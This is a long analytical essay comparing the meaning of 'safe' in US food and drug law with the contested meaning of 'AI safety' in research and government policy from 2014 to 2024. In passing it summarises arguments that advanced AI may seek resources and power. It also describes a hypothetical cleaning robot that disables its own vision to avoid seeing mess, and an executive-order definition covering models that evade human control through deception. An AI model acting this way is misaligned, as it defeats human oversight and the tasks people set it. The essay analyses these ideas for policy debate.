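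A zero threshold does make the FDA easier to hold accountable. Consumer groups could force it to act on Red No. 3 because they only had to show that the dye caused cancer in an appropriate test, not argue about how much risk was acceptable. But a zero threshold also means the law treats a risk of 1 in 19 billion like a serious one. Congress's auditor, GAO (1981), offered other frameworks for deciding about carcinogens, but Congress has never repealed the clause. It suspended the clause for saccharin, which millions of people wanted, and left it in force for less popular products.

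### Drugs and the weighing of benefits

Thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries from 1957, caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey used the 1938 Act to keep it off the market, repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its safety evidence was incomplete. However, the company had already legally given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental product.

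Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which tightened the rules for experiments on patients and ended the system in which a drug could go on sale if officials did nothing. The amendments also required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that their drugs worked, a requirement that had little to do with thalidomide. The FDA also applied this test to drugs it had cleared since 1938. By 1984 it had judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

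Proof of effectiveness changed the meaning of safety by giving officials evidence of benefits to weigh against the risks. The FDA had been weighing the two informally since at least the 1950s. The Supreme Court endorsed the practice in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), a case about laetrile, a substance from apricot stones that some people took for cancer. Dying patients argued that "safe" could have no meaning for them. The Court reasoned that a drug is unsafe for anyone if its potential to injure or kill is "not offset by the possibility of therapeutic benefit", and that a dying patient can still be harmed by choosing an ineffective drug over one that works. In 2012 Congress told the FDA to use a structured framework for weighing risks and benefits.

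This definition allowed the FDA to approve thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict controls to prevent patients from becoming pregnant. The drug was as toxic as ever, but its benefit to these patients was large enough to justify approval, whereas a food additive's benefits cannot offset its risks in this way.

### How classification moves the burden of proof

The law treats most vitamins, herbs and other dietary supplements as food, even though they look like drugs. In the early 1990s the FDA tried to regulate some of them as food additives, which would have made companies prove their safety. It argued that black currant oil was an "additive" because the seller had put it in a gelatin capsule. In 1993 a federal appeals court called this an "Alice-in-Wonderland" approach and accused the agency of using it to shift the burden of proof.

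The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 settled the matter in the industry's favour by removing supplement ingredients from the definition of a food additive. To take a supplement off the market as unsafe, the government ordinarily has to prove that it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk" when people use it as the label suggests. A company must usually send the FDA its safety evidence 75 days before selling a new ingredient, but it does not need approval.

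Ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight, shows how hard it can be for the government to prove a supplement unsafe. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997 but withdrew most of them after critics attacked the evidence. By the time the agency banned ephedra supplements in 2004, it had reports of more than 100 deaths. A manufacturer sued, leaving the ban in doubt until an appeals court upheld it in 2006. If ephedra had been a new drug, the manufacturer would have had to prove it was safe before selling it.

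Tobacco posed the opposite problem, because a test of safety would have been too strict. In 1996 the FDA declared nicotine a drug and cigarettes devices for delivering it, and it restricted sales and advertising to children. The Supreme Court struck down the rules by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that if cigarettes were drug devices, the FDA would have to ban them, because it considered them deadly and could not find them safe for any medical purpose. Yet Congress had passed six laws about tobacco since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, so she concluded that they "simply do not fit" the food and drug law.

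The FDA had argued that a ban might do more harm than good, because addicted smokers would turn to a black market. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the agency could consider this and choose a milder remedy. O'Connor replied that the law's test was whether a product was safe for its users, and that comparing the effects of different regulations was a separate question. Her reading follows the law's wording more closely. It also left the government with less power over cigarettes than over safer products such as cough drops, because cigarettes were so dangerous.

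Congress set a separate standard for tobacco products in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. A company that wants approval for a new product must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", not that the product is safe. The FDA considers the whole population, including the chance that smokers will switch to the product and that people who have never smoked will take it up. An e-cigarette could pass if it helped enough smokers to quit, even if it harmed its users, and could fail if it attracted too many teenagers.

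Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 did not need this approval, and Congress kept the power to ban cigarettes altogether. It also prohibited companies from suggesting to customers that FDA regulation makes a tobacco product safe.

### Who gives the words their meaning

Congress wrote these standards but left the FDA to work out what many of the words meant. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has since written about AI regulation, argues that this work gave the agency "conceptual power". This is the ability to shape the terms in which other people think about a problem, as distinct from the power to give orders or keep a product off the market. In 1963, for instance, the FDA divided the testing of new drugs on people into three phases, and companies, universities, investors and foreign regulators now plan research around them.

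Carpenter traces this power to the FDA's reputation among doctors, scientists, politicians and the public, which the thalidomide case greatly improved. He also finds that FDA officials were treating effectiveness as part of safety well before 1962. On this account, Congress partly wrote into law a definition that officials had already adopted without any vote.

Critics who believe that industries "capture" their regulators would explain this history differently. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Large drug companies can afford three phases of trials and many small competitors cannot, so the FDA's concepts might have lasted because they suit the companies it regulates. Since 1992 those companies have also paid fees that fund much of the FDA's drug review. In 2021 the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug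 Aduhelm because it cleared deposits from the brain, although none of the FDA's outside advisers had accepted the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. A congressional investigation later criticized how closely FDA officials had worked with the manufacturer.

Carpenter answered part of this objection in a 2004 article, *Protection without Capture*, with a mathematical model. It showed that a regulator who cared only about avoiding mistakes could still approve drugs from established companies faster, because it would know more about those companies. Favouritism towards big firms is therefore weak evidence for either capture or Carpenter's theory. The review of older drugs after 1962 is better evidence, because it is hard to explain as capture. The FDA imposed its idea of a well-controlled trial on companies that fought it in court, and hundreds of their products disappeared.

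Carpenter's account works less well outside drug regulation. Drug companies had to learn the FDA's vocabulary because they could not sell drugs without its approval. Supplement makers did not need that approval, and when the agency tried to stretch the word "additive" to cover their products, they persuaded Congress to overrule it. The table compares the main standards now in force.

| | Harms covered | Threshold | Burden of proof | Decider |
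|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food additives (1958) | Injury to health from the intended use | Reasonable certainty of no harm | Company, before sale | FDA |
| Additives that cause cancer (Delaney Clause, 1958) | Cancer in people or animals | Zero | Company, before sale; proof of a low risk does not help | FDA on whether a test counts; Congress fixed the result |
| GRAS ingredients (1958) | Same as for food additives | Reasonable certainty of no harm, generally recognized by experts | Company, but it need not show anyone its evidence | Company, unless the FDA challenges it |
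| New drugs (1938, amended 1962) | Harm to patients; lack of effect | Benefits outweigh risks for the labelled use | Company, before sale | FDA |
| Dietary supplements (1994) | Illness or injury from use as labelled | "Significant or unreasonable risk" | Government, usually after sale | FDA at first; a court if the company contests it |
| Pesticide residues (1996) | Harm from total exposure, with extra protection for children | Reasonable certainty of no harm | Company, before the EPA sets a limit | EPA |
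| New tobacco products (2009) | Harm to users and non-users | "Appropriate for the protection of the public health" | Company, before sale | FDA |

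## How "AI safety" became a government term, 2014 to 2024

In food and drug law, Congress put the word "safe" into statutes and left officials to work out what it meant. With AI, researchers and companies used the word for years before governments did, and for different problems. Some feared that people would lose control of advanced AI. Online platforms had "trust and safety" teams to deal with abusive posts. Other researchers studied harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and often called this work ethics. When the US and UK governments adopted the word between 2022 and 2024, they also inherited the disagreement about what it covers.

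### Loss of control and accidents

The fear of losing control of AI is about as old as AI research. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might dominate people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known modern case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarize the argument as follows. More capable AI systems will pursue long-term goals without supervision. Resources help with almost any goal, so such a system would have a reason to acquire them. This could bring it into conflict with people even if nobody designed it to be hostile.

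Two years later, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed a more practical agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper focused on accidents, in which a designer has a certain task in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Its running example was an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that was quicker than going around it, or switch off its own vision so that it saw no mess. It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or use methods on a factory floor that were only safe in an office. It would also need to learn which stray objects people wanted to keep, without asking about every candy wrapper.

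"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that talk of superintelligence can become "unnecessarily speculative" and that researchers can study accidents without it. The paper lists fairness, privacy, security and deliberate abuse as related problems that deserve support but are not its subject. Its definition of an accident depends on what the designer intended, so a system that harms other people while doing exactly what the company that built it wants has not caused an accident.

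Some later researchers used "safety" more broadly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a 2022 survey that added the monitoring of AI systems and "systemic safety", including work on cybersecurity threats that AI makes worse.

### The people behind the term

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied AI safety as a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They found that it drew on effective altruism, which is about doing as much good as possible; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and the study of threats to humanity's existence. Four activities held the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

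The paper illustrates this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models. Later she notices that the same community is influencing how companies, journalists and politicians think about AI. Money also helped the community gain influence. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of its projects through the FTX Future Fund, which closed within a year when his exchange went bankrupt. By then members were working in companies, universities and policy organizations, so their ideas kept reaching governments. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

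This is good evidence that a particular community promoted the term, but it doesn't show that everyone working on AI safety belonged to that community. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which most engineers can work on without a view about human extinction.

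But the two studies looked in different places. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the web forums where Ahmed and colleagues found much of the community's activity, and included only some unpublished papers. They also searched for "robust" as well as "safe", which probably brought in researchers who would not have described their work as AI safety. Their review shows that technical work on making AI reliable extends well beyond concerns about extinction. Ahmed and colleagues' study better shows whose ideas politicians were hearing.

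### Platform rules and present harms

Trust and safety teams at online platforms worried mainly about users harming one another through harassment, fraud or sexual exploitation. They mostly judged individual posts and accounts, and they could fail by removing too much as well as too little. *Safe and Effective Systems*, part of a 2022 White House handbook on AI, describes a platform whose automated moderation silenced Black people for quoting racist messages in order to criticize them, because the software did not distinguish the criticism from the abuse.

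Researchers who studied present harms had a different complaint about the accident agenda. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared that agenda with real failures. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber already had the kind of plan for inattentive operators that an engineer might have recommended. Managers could check recordings of how operators behaved, but they rarely did. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

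Another of their examples was IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the tool from learning from patients' records, so it learned from medical guidelines and journals. It could not adapt when a trial that included only four lung cancer patients changed how doctors treated the disease, and no doctor at the centre trusted it enough to use it on patients.

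Raji and Dobbe also pointed to harms that happen before a system makes any decision, such as low pay for the workers who label its data and the collection of millions of faces without consent. Comparing a system's behaviour with its designer's intentions would not reveal these harms. They also wanted the people affected to help set safety requirements, rather than "a small group of developers and entrepreneurs". A handful of chosen cases can't show how often failures have organizational causes, but the Uber crash shows that a company can have a safety feature and still be unsafe because nobody uses it.

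### How chatbots brought the meanings together

A language model learns from an enormous collection of text that contains both racist abuse and chemistry. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that models produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because their training text equipped them to. Developers use the same methods to prevent both. In the most common method, human raters compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind the raters prefer. This works because recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one.

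Christiano and Amodei had helped develop this method in a 2017 paper, as a way to give an AI system a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. Companies then used it to make chatbots "harmless". In a single exercise, a rater could mark down an insult, a recipe for a nerve agent and a message encouraging self-harm. Companies also filtered what users typed and what the model replied, much as platforms filter posts. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public could see the result in a chatbot that declined all three kinds of request in the same polite tone.

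Although these harms share a cause, one safety standard may not suit them all. A company might tolerate one insult in every thousand conversations, but not one working recipe for a nerve agent. Recipes are also harder to judge than insults, because only a specialist can tell whether one would work. If a developer reports a single average score for harmlessness, progress on insults could hide a failure on weapons.

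### "Safe and effective" AI

The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. The blueprint's five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. It therefore listed discrimination and privacy separately from safety. None of the principles mentioned weapons or loss of human control.

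"Safe and effective" is also what American law has required of new drugs since 1962, and the White House described a similar process for AI. Developers would test a system before release to show that it was safe and effective for its intended use, and they would have to reduce foreseeable harms from other uses. The tests could lead to a decision not to release the system. The handbook suggested that a system should perform at least as well as whatever it would replace, including people already doing the job. Outside researchers, journalists and auditors would get access to check the developer's evidence.

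The handbook's examples show that the White House was using "safe and effective" to cover more than physical injury. Hundreds of hospitals had installed a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it performed worse than its designer claimed and exhausted staff with false alarms. Stalkers had used a device for finding lost property to follow their victims, and people were using apps to make fake nude images of women. Some of one company's delivery drivers lost bonuses because cameras in their vans penalized them when other cars cut them off.

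The Blueprint gave nobody the power to block the sale of an AI system that failed its test. JD Supra's *White House Publishes Blueprint for AI* notes that it was neither binding nor official government policy. According to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), officials expected enforcement sector by sector, with the health department examining medical AI and the housing department investigating discrimination in housing prices. Each agency could use the powers it already had.

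### Executive Order 14110

By the autumn of 2023, governments were paying much more attention to the most capable models. On October 30, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It begins with eight principles. The first is that AI "must be safe and secure", which the order links to testing before use and to dangers involving biotechnology, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. Workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy each have their own principle. Wang reads the order as using "safety" for everything from civil rights to biological weapons. That reading fits the order's title better than its structure, which treats a biased hiring tool mainly as a civil rights problem.

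The order does not define "safe", but it defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a very large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding ways to carry out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to stop people using these abilities, so a chatbot that always refused to discuss nerve agents could still be covered.

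The definition mattered because companies developing such models had to report their safety test results to the government. For fraud, discrimination and invasions of privacy, Biden mostly told agencies to use existing law and write guidance. The order covered a wide range of harms, but its main new duty for AI companies applied only to models that might contribute to a catastrophe.

The order did mix the older meanings in its definition of "red-teaming", where testers try to make a system fail. The definition listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" alongside unexpected behaviour and misuse, so a developer's report on red-teaming could cover both insults and weapons, much as harmlessness training did.

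### Harris and the "full spectrum"

Two days later, before attending the UK's AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She agreed that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons might endanger humanity's existence. She then described an old man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the people who suffered them. She said that to define AI safety, governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

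The choice of words in Harris's speech was deliberate. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) reproduces a White House background note that lists "Defining AI Safety" among the speech's three goals. According to the note, many people in the policy debate wanted governments to have "an overriding focus" on catastrophe, and Harris would use her visit to argue for attention to present harms as well. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister and the summit's host, called the speech "incredibly significant" when they met that evening.

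Harris counted discrimination as part of "AI safety", whereas the Blueprint and Biden's order had mostly treated it as a separate concern. Her definition was the broadest an American leader had offered, but it covered only the first part of a safety standard, which is what kinds of harm count. She did not say how much risk in each category was too much or who would have to prove it. She pointed to existing laws, voluntary promises by companies and future legislation to settle those questions.

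### The Bletchley summit

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023).

The signatories acknowledged risks in housing, employment, health and justice, and called issues such as fairness, bias and privacy "critically important". That passage lists "safety" as just one of these issues, and the countries welcomed work on them in existing international bodies. The next paragraph, which begins "Particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", covers deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The countries' joint agenda focused on these frontier risks. The UK Government's press release put misuse and loss of control first and added that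 countries "also noted" risks such as bias and privacy.

The vagueness probably helped so many countries agree. They gave frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans, but set no threshold and created no body that could penalize a company.

### What the institutes were for

Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes that week. The UK government said its institute would test frontier models before and after release and explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. The institute was to advise the government and was not a regulator. Ministers dropped bias from its remit when they renamed it in 2025.

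Harris announced the American institute in her speech, saying that it would create "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". Bloomberg News' *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) reported that it would be part of the Commerce Department. Testing models for "public use" could cover ordinary consumer harms. By May 2024 the institute described its purpose as understanding and reducing the "risks of advanced AI", in a vision document that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote. The newer wording suggests a focus on frontier models, but does not exclude any particular harm.

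The table compares the harms in each document or announcement.

| | Discrimination, privacy and other everyday harms | Weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint (October 2022) | Yes, with discrimination and privacy separate from safety | Not in the five principles | Not in the five principles |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Yes, mostly separate from safety | Yes, as part of "safe and secure" | Yes, in the definition of a dual-use model |
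| Harris's speech (November 2023) | Yes, as part of AI safety | Yes | Only as "threats to humanity as a whole" |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Acknowledged, but outside the joint agenda | Yes | Yes |
| UK institute (November 2023) | Yes, including bias and misinformation | Yes | Yes |
| US institute (2023 and 2024) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### The dispute over a broad term

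Two weeks after Harris spoke, Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, objected to her approach in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023). He accepted that joining the two camps under one term was "smart politics", but feared that it would turn questions about power into questions about administration. Governments would ask whether a company had completed its audits and reports rather than whether it should collect so much data or monitor its workers so closely.

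Chen based this prediction on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American civil rights policy. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety and security" from white mobs. Murakawa argues that by condemning "lawless" violence, officials made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate. The goal changed from ending violence to modernizing the police, and reformers were left arguing about whether the state had followed fair procedures when it arrested, imprisoned or executed people. In Chen's view, AI campaigners might likewise be able to demand only better audits.

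The executive order gives Chen some support. Its firmest requirement for AI companies was to report test results, although it also addressed issues he cared about by warning against "undue worker surveillance" and endorsing collective bargaining. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favour a broad definition, concede that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of preventing harm. Hiring software that made no errors and treated every group equally might pass any safety test, but people could still object to one company deciding who gets hired across an industry.

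Chen's historical analogy shows that a safety campaign can narrow a debate, but not that campaigners would have won more without the word "safety". The Blueprint had focused on rights a year earlier, and it was not legally binding.

Supporters of a broad definition think that a narrow one loses allies. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that linking safety mainly to extinction excludes researchers who came to the subject for other reasons, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a company could use a narrow definition to talk about distant catastrophes while opposing rules on present harms. They also respond to the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophe, saying that work on it would still get priority wherever it was the best way to reduce harm, but not automatically.

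Wang argues that people can cooperate under a shared word without agreeing on what it means. Biden's order is the best example from this period. It combined technical rules for frontier models with attention to housing, work and education, and Chen notes that many groups applauded its attention to those subjects. A narrower order might have pleased only one of the two camps.

But the coalition did not get its programme into a statute. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a new order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's, including the work on civil rights and on dangerous models.

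## Can the dispute over the meaning of "AI safety" be settled?

People kept arguing about what "AI safety" covers after Trump revoked Biden's order. Facts or a dictionary can settle many arguments about a word, but Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described a kind they cannot settle, in which people endlessly dispute the proper use of a word and every side has reasonable arguments. If the argument about AI safety is of this kind, lawmakers who wait for experts to agree on a definition will wait forever. If the experts are instead talking about different things, lawmakers can give each thing its own name.

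### Contested and confused concepts

Gallie begins with people who disagree about a picture. If the question is whether it is an oil painting, they can examine the paint, because they agree on what "oil painting" means. But they may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it is a work of art, because they have different ideas of art. Gallie wanted to show that this second kind of dispute could be "perfectly genuine", and not a muddle or a clash of tastes.

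He illustrates this with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, that has no points and no judges. The champions are the team that plays best, and each team's supporters try to persuade everyone else that their team is the best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. But nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every team gives some weight to every skill.

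Gallie sets seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The word praises an achievement, as "the champions" does.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the word differently, has some grasp of their reasons, and defends its own use against theirs.
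6. All sides trace their use back to an original example, or "exemplar", whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that the competition between them sustains or develops the original achievement as well as possible.

The first five conditions describe how people use such a word. Gallie added the last two to answer a critic who might say that a team trying to bowl fast and a team trying to bowl straight are not competing for the same title, because they have different aims that happen to share a name. Gallie calls a concept that combines separate aims in this way "radically confused", and the remedy is to use two words. He replies that the teams are playing the same game if they all learned it by imitating the same earlier team, even if each admired something different about that team.

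Gallie's real examples are art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life. Democracy can mean mainly that a majority can remove its government, that every citizen has an equal chance of reaching office, or that citizens take part in politics all the time. Supporters of each view look back to a long tradition of revolts against inequality, and many include the French Revolution in it. Gallie admits that none of his examples fits his account perfectly. Art draws on several separate traditions, and he is unsure whether competition over the word "democracy" is improving democracy or just inflaming conflicts between nations.

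A dispute that never ends can still contain good arguments. Gallie imagines a wavering supporter who changes sides after seeing another team play brilliantly. The team's other opponents don't change sides, but they are impressed too and recognize that its play has some merit. He hoped that recognizing that a concept was contested would lead people to take their opponents more seriously. He also saw a danger that they would make a "ruthless decision to cut the cackle" and give up on persuasion.

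### Concepts, conceptions and heated arguments

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction that is more useful to people who write rules, between a concept, such as fairness, and a conception, which is a particular theory of what fairness requires. In a 1972 essay for The New York Review of Books, he imagined telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He would have some examples in mind, but he would expect the children to apply the rule to situations he had not considered. If a child convinced him that one of his examples was wrong, he would not think he had changed the rule, because he had given them the concept of fairness and left them to develop a conception. If he had told them to decide hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics, he would have given them a conception himself.

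Dworkin was mainly concerned with the US Constitution, which bans "cruel and unusual" punishments. The death penalty was normal when the ban was adopted, so it would be allowed if the framers had meant to impose their own conception of cruelty. Dworkin thought they had appealed to the concept of cruelty instead, so judges have to work out for themselves whether execution is cruel. Judges can get the answer wrong, so they are not free to decide as they like. Appealing to a concept also requires some common ground. In Dworkin's account, people share a concept when they agree on many standard cases and use them to test the harder ones.

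Another legal philosopher, Jeremy Waldron, thinks that lawyers have misused Gallie's idea. Waldron (2002), in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, searched law journals and found more than 40 subjects described as "essentially contested", including bankruptcy, motherhood, boycotts and harm. Many of the articles meant only that people argued fiercely about the subject and showed no sign of stopping. But "essentially" means that the disagreement extends to the concept's central cases. Two people can argue about whether a bluish-green coat is green and still agree that grass is. With democracy, they disagree about the central cases too, since some consider the United States a model democracy and others a poor example.

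Waldron also warns that the label can become an excuse for ignoring criticism. Anyone who uses it should be able to show that the dispute deepens people's understanding. He believes the rule of law passes this test. In *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept* (2021), he even argues that people can use the ideal better because they inherited it with rival definitions instead of one.

### Testing AI safety against the conditions

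AI safety easily meets several of Gallie's conditions. "Safe" is a word of praise, which is why companies want to use it. A chatbot's safety has several parts, such as refusing to help with weapons, not encouraging a distressed user to self-harm, and staying under human control. The meaning of AI safety also changes unpredictably. In 2016 the best-known research agenda discussed a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, but not teenagers confiding in chatbots. At least in government, people who define the term differently know that others dispute their definition. The White House planned Kamala Harris's London speech partly as an answer to people who wanted a narrower meaning.

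The condition about ranking the parts is harder to meet. Some definitions do rank them, as in Gallie's bowling example. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Hendrycks and colleagues, who in 2021 defined safety research in machine learning as work to make the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". That definition puts some risks first but leaves room for others. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also quote Dalrymple and colleagues, who in 2024 described "The AI Safety Problem" as the danger that advanced AI might cause human extinction or permanently disempower people. That description leaves out harms such as a biased hiring tool, so people who define the problem this way are removing parts of the concept rather than ranking them.

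There is some evidence that competition has improved the idea of AI safety. Raji and Dobbe's criticism of the early accident research, for example, drew attention to managers who fail to use the safety features they have. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report that disputes about extinction have created "a divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere" among researchers. Gallie accepted that a contest could do more harm than good, and it is unclear whether this one has.

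### The missing exemplar

Of the conditions for an essentially contested concept, AI safety least meets the requirement of a shared exemplar. The groups that use the term came to it from separate traditions, and none of them looks back to an exemplar like the French Revolution for democracy. The groups may therefore simply be using one name for different aims.

Gallie was fairly lenient about exemplars, and for democracy he accepted "a number of historically independent but sufficiently similar traditions". But the democratic movements he had in mind all opposed inequality, whereas people in the traditions behind AI safety do not even examine the same thing. A moderator judges a post, an engineer judges a product, and somebody worried about loss of control judges a machine's goals.

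Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest a possible exemplar by presenting AI safety as a continuation of older safety work on aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. That exemplar fits the product-harm meaning and part of the catastrophic-risk meaning, because nuclear engineers also plan for rare disasters. It is less convincing for loss of control because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of a machine that acts on its own goals.

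Waldron's work contains a better reply. He doubts that the rule of law has an exemplar either. He suggests that people who invoke it share a problem that has occupied people for 2,500 years, which is how to make laws rule when people have to write and enforce them. Clear rules, separation of powers and judge-made law are rival solutions. Similarly, the groups concerned with AI safety might share the problem of how to use AI without hurting anyone.

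But solutions to Waldron's problem conflict, since a country that gives judges the last word cannot also give it to the legislature. A company, by contrast, can stop its chatbot both from explaining nerve agents and from insulting people. The groups do compete for money, staff and politicians' attention, but that is a dispute about priorities, which they could have without disagreeing about what any word means.

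One way to check is to restate the dispute without the word "safe" and see whether any disagreement remains. One person might call a chatbot safe because it refuses all help with weapons, while another calls it unsafe because it encourages a teenager to self-harm. Without the word, both can agree that the chatbot is unlikely to cause mass death and that it contributed to an injury, which resolves their disagreement. Harris's disagreement with people who wanted governments to concentrate on catastrophe would continue, because the two sides would still want officials to prioritize different problems.

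Dworkin's standard cases, however, provide weak evidence of a single concept of AI safety, roughly that of AI that does not cause serious harm. Nearly everyone would call the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian unsafe, and would say the same of a chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent. But this concept is too general to settle whether a racist insult or a biased loan decision makes an AI system unsafe, and people most need help with cases like these.

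On balance, "AI safety" looks more like several concepts with one name than a single contested concept. Gallie's theory fits better with disputes within each meaning, where the people who disagree share a tradition. People who agree to discuss only injuries to users can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable and whether benefits can make up for it. American food and drug law lets benefits make up for risk in some cases but not in others.

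### Cooperating without agreement

Wang explains the shared word differently, as a boundary object, something different groups can work on together while each understands it in its own way. This reading does not need an exemplar. Wang compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Supporters of both documents could say they wanted safe AI, but a model could satisfy the bill and fail the Blueprint's test by discriminating against people, and a model that followed the Blueprint could still cause a catastrophe.

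Export controls on advanced chips are another of Wang's examples. People who want to stay ahead of China support them, and so do people who want fewer developers to be able to build powerful models. But Wang thinks the shared word "safety" can also hide a difficult choice. Export controls might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they might also add to it if they increase tension with China, and this is easy to miss if everyone calls them safety measures.

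Gallie's teams know they are fighting over a title, but people who share a boundary object may not notice that they disagree. Wang proposes asking "safety for whom?" to help them notice. Someone who fears human extinction may find the question pointless, since the answer is everyone, but it matters much more to someone who studies how automated hiring treats women and racial minorities.

This is probably the best account of how the word worked in 2023, when 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration without agreeing on what safety meant. Countries can leave the meaning open as long as nobody has to apply the word to a particular product. An official deciding whether a company can release a model needs one answer, and different meanings of safety may give conflicting answers.

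### The argument for the broadest definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, rather than how people use the term. Philosophers call this method conceptual engineering. They first distinguish a person's manifest concept, which the person believes they are using, from their operative concept, which governs what they do. Suppose the staff of an AI company say that safety means preventing harm from AI, but the company assigns bias to an "ethics" team that is separate from its "safety" team. Their manifest concept of safety includes bias, but their operative concept does not.

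They then compare three conceptions:

- Under the Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI.
- Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems.
- Under the Engineering Conception, research belongs if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

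The first test is whether a conception explains why typical AI safety research forms a single field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Catastrophic Conception does not, because most technical research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A technique for explaining how a model reaches its answers, for example, might help developers reduce bias or prevent the model from helping someone build a bomb. The Engineering Conception leaves out work that is generally counted as AI safety, including Bostrom's philosophical argument that machines might seek power and proposals to license large models. A conception broader than the Safety Conception would group together projects that have nothing in common.

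The second test is whether a conception helps to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each with a different conception of AI safety. Each community uses its conception to rank projects, and governments use it to choose which experts to consult. The first community ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second automatically ranks work on present harms last, and the third automatically ranks anything that is not engineering last. They conclude that the first would prevent the most harm.

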